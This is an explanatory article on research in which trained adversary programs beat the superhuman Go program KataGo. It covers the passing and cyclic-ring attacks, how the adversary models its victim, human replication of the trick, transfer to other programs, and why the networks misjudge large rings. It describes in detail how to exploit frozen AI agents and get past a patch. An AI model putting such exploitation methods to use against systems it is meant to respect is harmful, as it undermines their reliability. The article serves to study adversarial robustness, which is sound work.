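# Why skilled humans seldom lose to odd opponents while trained game agents do

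## What counts as an odd opponent, and how game programs are trained

Computer programs have played the board game Go better than any human since 2017. One of the strongest is KataGo, an open-source program that many professionals use to study the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won 97.3% of its games against a version set to play well above human level. Yet the second program plays weak moves from the opening on, and a Go novice on the research team beat it. Skilled people seldom lose to opponents like that, so it is puzzling that KataGo, which beats skilled people, loses to this one.

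An *odd opponent* is one whose moves are legal but rare in the player's experience, and who is not strong against players in general. A champion with a surprising new opening does not count, because she beats nearly everyone and a loss to her needs no special explanation. A beginner who makes the usual mistakes does not count either, because those mistakes are familiar. Wang and colleagues similarly would have hesitated to call their method an attack if it had simply produced a better Go player than KataGo. Oddness also depends on who is playing. A club player has met hundreds of people with different habits, some of them bad, while KataGo has learned almost entirely from games against itself.

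Ratings and match results measure average strength, which is how well a player does against the opponents it happens to meet. Worst-case strength is how well it does against whichever opponent does best against it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why one might expect Go programs with high average strength to have high worst-case strength too: they outplay humans by a huge margin, an attacker can only make legal moves, and their training is already a contest in which each side tries to win.

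### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, which the American Go Association's one-page rules call a "block". An empty point next to a group is a liberty. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

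An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of points, that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive, meaning the opponent can never capture it, because that would require filling both eyes at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is dead. Players usually leave dead stones on the board, since the opponent can capture them whenever necessary. But whether a group is dead also depends on the stones around it. If those stones don't have two eyes of their own, the two sides race to fill each other's liberties, and the group that seemed dead may win.

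The game ends when both players pass. *The game of Go* sets out the Tromp–Taylor rules, under which each player scores the points their stones occupy or surround. White also gets a bonus, called komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5 points so that no game could end in a draw. Human players normally agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them, but in the tests on KataGo a computer scored the board without any such agreement.

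### How an AlphaZero-style program learns

KataGo follows a training method that DeepMind introduced as AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that was given the rules of the game but no human games to copy.

The program's core is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers that takes a board position as input. It has two main outputs. The *policy head* assigns each move a probability, which is high for moves that are likely to be good. The *value head* estimates the chance of winning from that position.

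The program chooses its move by building a tree of possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move the policy head rates highest. It walks down the tree from the current position, preferring moves that have a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few previous tries. At the end of the walk it adds one new position, runs the network on it, and averages the resulting value into every position along the path. Then it starts another walk. The number of positions it adds before moving is its number of *visits*, the usual measure of how much a program looks ahead. In a match it plays the move that the search tried most often.

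Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search, and that the program plays better than any human once it has more than 128 visits a move. It was using 4,096 visits a move when it lost 97.3% of its games.

To train the network, the program plays itself. The network begins with random numbers, so the first games are close to random too. Both sides choose their moves by search, and the rules decide the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For every position the program stores three things: the position itself, the share of tries that the search gave to each move, and the final result. As *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the next step, training draws examples evenly from the most recent rounds of games and adjusts the network to reduce a single error score:

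l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the gap between the value head's estimate *v* and the actual result. The second term, summed over all moves, is small when the policy head's probabilities *p* match the search's preferences π. The last term, weighted by *c*, keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ from growing too large. The adjusted network then plays the next games. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go this way, simulating 800 continuations for each move.

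The loop works because the network plays better with search than alone. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that search may find that a promising move allows a strong reply, or that a dull-looking move leads to a good position. Training the network on these corrections gives the next search a better first guess. The paper also cautions that a search using little compute adds little if it mostly repeats the network's initial preference. The network therefore improves where search overturns its judgement, and a misjudgement that search also misses can persist for a long time.

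The two heads learn at different speeds. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, David Wu points out that each game provides many move choices to learn from but only one result. If the program lost because it misjudged one region of the board, the result alone doesn't show which region. Wu therefore had the network also predict who would own each point at the end of the game. These predictions don't directly choose moves, but learning to make them sped up training considerably.

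This loop never gives the network a different kind of opponent. Wu does add randomness. At the start of a full training search, noise makes up a quarter of the weight in the policy's probabilities, so that the search tries unexpected moves. This helps with a single surprising move, but it is much less likely to produce a strange plan that one side carries through for a hundred moves, because both sides go back to playing normally after the odd move. The program's name reflects this solitary training. Wu said in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that he took it from *kata*, the martial-arts forms that people practise alone.

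When training stops, the network stops changing. Such a *frozen agent* repeats its mistakes, so anyone who finds a plan that beats it can use the plan again. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker through *victim-play*, in which one program, the *adversary*, learns by playing many games against a frozen *victim*.

### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure of worst-case strength. Write u(A, B) for the average score of agent A against opponent B, and let b(A) be A's *best response*, the opponent that pushes this score as low as it can go. Let V be the fair value of the game, which is what A would get if both sides played perfectly. The exploitability of A is then

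e(A) = V − u(A, b(A))

or, in words, how much more than the fair value a best-responding opponent can win from A. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average this quantity over the two seats at the table. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero.

The KataGo result gives a worked example. Score a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Go is not quite symmetric, since Black moves first, but if each player takes each colour equally often the advantages cancel and V is 0. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games and loses the other 2.7% earns

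0.973 × 1 + 0.027 × (−1) = 0.946

a game on average. KataGo's average score against it is −0.946, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0 − (−0.946) = 0.946, out of a possible maximum of 1. The figure is a lower bound because the adversary need not be the best response, and some other opponent might win every time. It is also an estimate from 1,000 games, which leaves a margin of roughly 0.02 either way.

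Nobody can compute exactly how exploitable a Go agent is. Finding a best response requires going through the whole tree of possible games, and Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in Go at about 10^170. They instead freeze the agent and train a learner against it. In games small enough to check, this came close to the exact value. For one agent in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, the learner recovered 93% of it.

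The same experiment shows that an ordinary match can greatly understate how exploitable an agent is. A strong opponent won 0.72 a game from that poker agent, although the agent's exploitability, calculated exactly, was 2.39 a game. The opponent played good poker without looking for this agent's particular faults.

Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one line of play that beats it is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to their best response. By this measure almost any imperfect player of Go or chess may look terrible, humans included, so it is more useful to ask how hard the winning line is to find. Tseng and colleagues accordingly consider how much computation an attacker needs and whether the victim can protect itself by searching longer. They also define a program as "human robust" if no opponent can induce it to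 make a game-losing blunder that a human would not make.

### When A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A

A game is *transitive* if A always beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game, and the KataGo result shows the same pattern: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and an amateur beats the adversary. Common rating systems such as Elo assign each player one number and predict results from the difference, so no set of three ratings can fit these results.

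*Non-transitivity* by itself is unsurprising in Go. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the one before it, with the first beating the last. The proof relies on players being able to use their early moves as signals. Strategies can in effect identify one another while the result is still open, then win or lose in any chosen pattern.

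Such strategies are weak, however, and Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to shrink as skill rises, until at the top the better player nearly always wins. KataGo's losses are hard to reconcile with that expectation. It could still hold if KataGo is further from perfect play than its superiority over humans suggests, since a near-perfect player would not have such a weakness. Either way, superiority over humans is weak evidence of worst-case strength. Czarnecki and colleagues also suggested that cycles may cause far more trouble for learning algorithms than for people, because an algorithm trained only to beat certain opponents can settle on a strategy that beats them but is otherwise easy to exploit.

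### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training data for a reason that does not hold in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned the locations instead of the shapes. Nothing in the training pictures made shape the better rule, so more pictures of the same kind would not have helped. Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart but were smelling the paint. A tendency to take shortcuts therefore does not, by itself,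 distinguish programs from people.

### Four possible explanations

Several differences between skilled people and trained programs could explain the contrast, and more than one may contribute. A person may have a general idea of a group and its liberties that applies to any shape, while the network's rules may fit only the common shapes. The players may also differ in how they check a first judgement, since KataGo's search relies on the same network whose judgement needs checking. Learning during play could matter too, because a person who loses twice to the same trick will probably look out for it in the third game, while a program that is no longer being trained will not.

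The remaining possibility is that the tests faced by humans and programs differ more than the players do. The adversary trained for about a million games, mostly against frozen copies of KataGo, and could run KataGo's network on any position. No human master has faced an opponent with that kind of preparation.

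## The weak player that beats the strongest Go programs and loses to amateurs

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues released the first version of their paper, in which an adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. Later versions added a second adversary, which captures large groups of KataGo's stones. They presented the full work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2023. The network they attacked dates from 2022, when it was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating. Newer networks have trained on positions from the attack, so the older network's losses don't directly apply to them.

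Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, helped inspire the project by building a board position that KataGo played badly. The paper shows an example of this kind of position, in which Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining them, because together they enclose a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black joins those two. Otherwise, Black joins any other two. A person can follow this strategy without thinking ahead, yet when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Such a position is very unlikely to arise in a real game, so it didn't show whether an opponent could get KataGo into serious trouble using only legal moves from an empty board.

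### How the adversary learned

The adversary can query KataGo's network freely but cannot read its weights. Anyone who owns a copy of the program has this level of access.

The adversary's network is small, needing about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs to evaluate a position. The researchers started it from random numbers, partly because they wanted it to find weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger version of KataGo. In victim-play it learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, since learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

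Its search also differs from the usual kind. In self-play, a program can assume that its opponent chooses moves as it would itself, because the opponent is a copy. Against KataGo that assumption is wrong, so the adversary's search treats the two sides differently. On its own turns it keeps to the ordinary search rule and follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(n − 1) / (1 + n(c))

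Here V(c) is the average value found so far after move *c*, p(c) is the probability that the adversary's policy head gives that move, n is the number of positions already searched from this point on, and n(c) is the number of those that come after *c*. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried. On KataGo's turns, the search instead runs KataGo's network and draws a reply at random from the probabilities of its policy head. It can therefore find a plan that works only because KataGo tends to answer it badly, which an ordinary search would discard because it models the opponent as replying well.

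The replies drawn in this way are KataGo's first choices, without any search. Running a full KataGo search for every imagined reply would be more exact but would take a great deal of computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could require up to about 2.5 million network evaluations. Wang and colleagues used the version without search for most of their work.

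A random network loses nearly every game to a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. KataGo's extra task of predicting who will own each point helps somewhat, because even a lost game shows who owned each point. The researchers also arranged the victims in order of strength. The second adversary began against a very early KataGo network and worked through eleven networks up to the newest, all without search. It then faced the newest one at 2 visits, 4 visits and so on up to 131,072. It moved to the next victim after winning more than half its games, or three quarters once the victim was searching.

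### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's newest network playing without search. Training the adversary took about 20 days of computation on a V100 graphics processor. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary needed at most about 0.13% as much computation.

The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board, except for some scattered adversary stones that a human would consider dead. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the computer scores the board as it stands. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The scattered stones therefore keep most of KataGo's area from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

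KataGo's losses were fair under the rules used, though a Go player may object that it had really won, since two humans would have agreed to remove the dead stones. KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. It also badly misjudged its position under these rules. In a sample of 250 games, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning after its last stone, and its average forecast was a win by 134.5 points, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network forecast the results of the same games almost perfectly, so the positions weren't too hard for a neural network to judge. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because they were so unlike the ones in its self-play.

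Still, this first attack worked only when KataGo did little or no search. When KataGo searched just 8 visits a move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. Against KataGo without search, even a program that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White, mostly because of the komi bonus.

The researchers stopped the attack with a fixed rule that KataGo could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. The patch hardly changed KataGo's strength in ordinary play, but it created a new flaw. In some positions whoever moves first loses stones, so it is best to pass, but the patched program had to move. Another adversary learned to set up those positions, but it lost to KataGo without the patch. Any new attack on the patched program therefore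 had to work on the original as well.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers considered cancelling the run that trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped. One of them recalled this in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's 2023 summary of its work.

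An expert Go player on the team looked through games from different stages of that training. Early on, the adversary won by captures that followed no plan he could recognise. After about 220 million training steps, it got KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties, next to many adversary stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and the adversary would then capture all the connected stones. This worked only when KataGo searched little. From about 270 million steps, the target was usually a *cyclic group*, which is a group of stones that forms a closed loop. Towards the end of training, the group was already beyond saving several moves before its capture, and the adversary began to win even when KataGo searched deeply.

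A very early KataGo network held up better than the newest one against the attack at 220 million steps. The expert attributed this to the weaker network's many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the large group. He noted that human beginners do the same because they can't tell when a defence is needed. A strong player gains points by leaving safe groups alone, but can lose a group by wrongly judging it safe.

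Training the finished adversary took 2,223 V100 days, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched program playing at 4,096 visits. The final results, with the adversary always using 600 visits, were as follows.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
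|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The wins against the original program show that this attack doesn't depend on the patch. The win rate at 10 million visits is the most striking, because that much search can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. But it comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't make it reliably safe.

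The adversary gives up most of the board for one capture, so it tends to win by a lot or lose by even more. In ten sample games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, shown on the project's web page *Cyclic attack*, it won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary also needs a large board, winning only at 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes at which it built rings.

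### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analyses a typical game in detail on the project's web page *Game analysis*. He is a 6-dan player, which is a high amateur grade. KataGo plays Black, with the passing patch and 1,600 visits a move, against a slightly earlier version of the adversary.

White plays poorly from the start. By move 9, KataGo, playing Black, has an estimated chance of winning above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have a large advantage in Black's place.

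At move 20 White starts building a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board, which is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre that KataGo's network estimates it can ignore several white moves there.

White starts to use the dead stones at move 74. Over the next hundred moves or more, it leads Black into forming a ring around them in the top left and gradually surrounds the ring. Unless the ring can make two eyes, break out or capture white stones, it will run out of liberties, partly because of the stones inside it.

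KataGo, playing Black, has its last chance to save the ring at move 189. A straightforward move would save it and leave Black winning by a huge margin, but KataGo plays elsewhere. Pelrine writes that any human at KataGo's usual level would find the saving move trivial, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find it too. This is an expert's estimate, not a test with beginners, but the danger is elementary because the opponent has surrounded a group that has no second eye. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

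In games of this kind, KataGo's value head typically gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate collapses late, often just one move before the capture, and sometimes swings back and forth first. In a second game on the same page, KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Its estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248, below 1% at 250, above 99% at 254, below 1% at 266, 99% at 268 and below 1% at 272. The adversary captured the ring on move 273. The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

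In all ten of the adversary's losses that the expert examined, it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four, it could have captured the ring but gave KataGo time to save it, partly because its search modelled KataGo as playing without search, and KataGo without search would have left the ring undefended. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. This is weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger, because most of the moves that broke through were also normal ways to finish a game it was winning.

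### People against the adversary

Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black, according to the project's page *Human games*. He won both games against the passing adversary by more than 250 points.

Because four games by one team member would be weak evidence, the researchers put the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu grades run from around 30 for a complete beginner down to 1, followed by the dan grades, so 17 kyu is the level of someone who has learned the basics. However, the adversary had never trained against people, and its search predicted KataGo's replies no matter who it was playing.

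### People using the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He first places a small group and leads the program to surround it with a ring of stones. He then surrounds the ring from outside and secures the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

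He used this method on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest program available there, and won 14 of 15 games. He captured the ring in the game he lost too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat a version of KataGo that used 100,000 visits a move and a newer network than the one the adversary had trained against.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker Go player can have on the board before play begins. He gave it three, then five, then nine, and won every time. In the nine-stone game, the program's stones surrounded his inner group from the start. When he completed his encirclement at move 141, it had many gaps, and the program could easily have saved its group or captured some of the surrounding stones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional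 with a nine-stone start would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

People fare much worse against KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it in a three-game match with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that he lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. In the second, he chose a long, well-studied opening to leave KataGo less room to catch up, and he had five hours for the game while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). So the best human player needed two stones from KataGo to win the match narrowly, while a strong amateur could give a KataGo-based program nine. Differences in the programs and conditions can hardly explain a gap of eleven stones in favour of the weaker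 player.

Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat top programs by pretending to be stupid. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described messy play that the program follows passively until it loses, even with a nine-stone head start. He added that he would certainly have won in 2017 if he had known the trick. Nobody can test that claim because DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the match.

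The trick is easy to use but was hard to find. Players had been studying with KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited either weakness before their adversaries did. Large rings are rare in normal games, and a person looking for a weakness would also have had to guess that KataGo handled these rings badly.

### Other programs

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested it, without further training, on two other open-source programs that play above human level. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF OpenGo had 80,000, according to the project's *Transfer* web page. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

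The exact win rates are uncertain because there were so few wins, but a player of about 17 kyu should not win any games. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, with a weaker network than the one tested here. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, and the actual replies kept differing from those predictions.

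An experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggested why the rates weren't higher. He thinks the programs misjudge the same final positions, but the adversary has memorised a route to them that suits KataGo's usual play. For most of the game the victim is far ahead and has many moves that win about equally well. Another program may choose a different one and ruin the plan by accident. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often makes mistakes that it never learned to avoid because KataGo seldom punishes them.

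He observed that human attackers, by contrast, close off every way out once they have a winning position, including those the program has shown no sign of using. Their version of the attack should therefore carry over better to other programs, and the few results available are consistent with this. Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000. The commenter also pointed out that most people are much less reliable than the adversary at building the ring against KataGo, because they haven't practised against its habits as much.

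Timbers and colleagues separately trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. It won 90% of its games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits played at a level between that of a top-300 human and slightly above the best human. One member of Wang's group thinks the attack exploited a different weakness, based on an example board in an early version of the Timbers paper.

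The cyclic attack also works on Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, three other strong Go programs, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*. Like KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, they use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from neighbouring points. The researchers suspected that this shared design might make the programs vulnerable, so they trained one with a different kind of network, but the original attack beat it too.

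## What the Go network gets wrong about stones in a ring

KataGo misjudges rings so regularly that its network has probably learned a rule that fails on them. In an online discussion in 2023, Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties in a way that works for groups that branch but gives far too high a total for groups that loop back on themselves. A ring would then look safe when it is nearly out of liberties.

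### Passing sums from stone to stone

Each layer of a convolutional network computes a set of numbers for every point on the board, using only the previous layer's numbers for that point and the points next to it. Information therefore moves one point per layer and may need dozens of layers to cross a large group. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next.

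A group's liberties may lie far apart, but the network can add them up by passing sums along the stones. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a sum of 3 from its eastern neighbour, it passes a sum of 4 to its western neighbour. Sums travel eastwards in the same way. If the group is shaped like a tree, with branches that never rejoin, each liberty reaches each stone once and the total is right. In a ring, however, a sum can travel back to the stone where it started.

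An example much simpler than a real network shows the effect. Eight stones in a row have 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 liberties of their own, 4 in total. At each step, every stone adds its own liberties to the sum it last received from the left and passes the result to the right. It does the same in the other direction. It estimates the whole group's liberties by adding its own to the latest sums from both sides.

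In an open chain, the third stone eventually receives 1 from the left, where the first two stones have one liberty in total, and 2 from the right. Adding its own liberty gives 4. The other seven stones also reach 4, and more steps don't change the totals because no new sums come in from the ends.

If the two ends are joined to make a ring, the sum that reaches a stone from the left after eight steps has passed through all eight stones, including that stone itself, so it is 4. The sum from the right is also 4. A stone with no liberty of its own therefore gets a total of 8, and a stone with one gets 9. Each further lap adds another 8.

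| Steps | Estimates in the open chain | Estimates in the closed ring |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 or 9 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 or 17 |

Stopping after four steps would almost fix the error in the ring, but it would cause an error in the open chain, because some stones would not yet have received sums from the far end. No fixed number of steps works for every group. A correct method has to record which stones a sum has already passed through so that it doesn't count them again.

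Wu points out that programmers often make the same mistake. Code that follows connections from point to point is shorter if it doesn't record the places it has visited, but without that record it works only on trees and fails on loops. For a network, keeping such a record would use up capacity and be harder to learn. The layers also don't share weights, so training has to teach each step of the process separately.

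The network would gain little in training from learning the harder method. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Large rings matter only if the group isn't already safe for some other reason, and Wu estimates that such rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. The simple rule would therefore be right in more than 99.9% of games, which makes it what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut.

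### What happens when the ring is broken

Wu's main evidence comes from editing many positions in which the adversary had caused KataGo to misjudge a ring. He changed them so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, but kept the inner group surrounded and preserved the other features that mattered to the fight. KataGo then judged the positions correctly. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the inner group.

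Wu also entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. All three badly misjudged them, so the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are not evidence that those programs evaluate rings correctly.

Wu was commenting on a post whose author doubted that loops fully explain the failure, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view. He argued that the ring must be what matters, because KataGo copes with inside liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

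A harder problem for the hypothesis is that KataGo's network doesn't have to count liberties itself. According to Wang and colleagues, a hand-written algorithm counts them and feeds the result to the network. KataGo has this input because Go programs occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured, even when an intermediate human player would have seen it easily. But a group's survival doesn't depend only on its current liberties, so the network still has to estimate whether the group can make eyes, connect to other stones or win a race. It may add up something else round the ring in the same faulty way. Wu's edits show that the loop causes the error, but not which quantity the network gets wrong.

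Wang and colleagues found in the adversary's games that KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing. A network that worked exactly like the toy example would get the right total there, because the gap stops the sums. Perhaps KataGo treats stones as connected when their owner could easily connect them, which is usually a sensible assumption in Go. That would also explain why Wu's edits worked, since he broke the rings by cutting through them with the opponent's stones.

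Wu presented the liberty count as a hypothesis. He was over 70% confident in the broader claim that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples are the main reason for the error, even if the details are wrong. He saw further support in KataGo's later training, in which a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started with a ring already on the board. Within two months, the network judged many ring positions very differently. Wu reasoned that if so few examples could have that effect, rings must have been much rarer before.

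### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues tried to find where in KataGo's network the error arises. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a ring. They made each pair by swapping the colours of one or two stones or moving one stone by a single point. They chose changes that had almost no effect on the score and did not alter the best move or the safety of any group. A Go player would judge both positions the same way, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated them very differently.

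The researchers then compared what the network computed for the two positions, layer by layer and without any search. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 25, the numbers for the two positions were still fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board, not just near the changed stone.

Two of these channels stood out both for a ring from a real game and for one the researchers built by hand, but less for a ring that was safe anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the loop affects the network's judgement less when the group really is safe, though the "broken" ring in that pair could also still be completed. As a control, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and neither channel stood out.

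They also kept the position fixed and compared the network that the adversary had beaten with a later one trained on ring positions. The same channels differed as when they had removed the ring.

This links the channels to rings but doesn't show that they cause the error. In the comparison between networks, clear differences had already appeared by about layer 16 and grew sharply around layer 21, so Wang and colleagues caution that the problem may start before layer 26. As a next step, they suggest a more direct test, which is to alter the channels and see whether KataGo's evaluation improves.

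The comparison also doesn't show that the channels count liberties. The differences cover the whole board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is, so the channels could instead hold a general estimate of who is winning. That estimate would change if an earlier layer had misjudged a large group. KataGo can spread such an estimate quickly. Its author told Go Magic that he had added components that combine information from the whole board within a single layer, for example about which player is ahead. These components probably don't solve the ring problem because a summary of the whole board doesn't record which stones connect to which.

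Haoxing Du, who had studied the inside of Leela Zero's network, took part in the same discussion as Wu. She thought it was probably not that hard to roughly understand why the attack works, although a group that had studied a problem related to liberty counting hadn't got very far. Nobody seems to have published a step-by-step account of the error since.

### A program without convolutions

If convolutions are to blame, a strong program without them should handle rings better. Tseng and colleagues built one with a vision transformer, a kind of network first developed for images. It divides the board into two-by-two squares of points, and in each layer every square can draw directly on information from every other square, without that information having to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

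The researchers trained the program through self-play, using only games by transformer networks. They started with 4 layers, then moved to 8 and finally 16. They estimate that the final program was slightly stronger than any human on record when it used 65,536 visits a move. A version that used the same number of visits but ran 64 searches in parallel, which weakened it somewhat, won two of three games against professionals.

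The transformer still failed on rings. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After a further 409 V100 days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring he built himself. According to the page *Vision transformer*, he gave his surrounding stones plenty of liberties so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early to save its group.

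For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The adversary that had trained against the transformer easily beat this network, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness found only in transformers. Both kinds of network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

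The transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, where the shorter rings should have helped if 16 layers were too few to analyse a large ring. The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance on average over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance dropped to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the original position correctly too. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would solve the problem, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

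The result rules out convolutions as the sole cause, but it doesn't refute Wu's whole account. Wu had written that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. His point about the missing record could also apply to a transformer, because direct access to distant squares doesn't by itself give the network a record of which stones it has already counted. And if rings are rare in training, a rule that ignores them will still be right nearly all the time.

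Mixing convolutional and transformer blocks seems to help more. Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. They started games against the cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, and played each position 30 times. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

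These figures don't contradict the 78% that Tseng and colleagues reported, because Ju and colleagues used the original adversary without training it further against their network. Nobody knows how well the mixed network would do against an attacker that had adapted to it.

Ju and colleagues also directly measured how well the networks judged the rings. Each network predicted who would own the points at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the researchers averaged the squared errors. A network that always answered 0, meaning "undecided", would score 1, and one that was always confidently wrong would score 4. The convolutional network scored 2.58 and the mixed network 1.07. So the transformer blocks removed most of the confident mistakes, but the mixed network was still no better on average than one that always answered 0.

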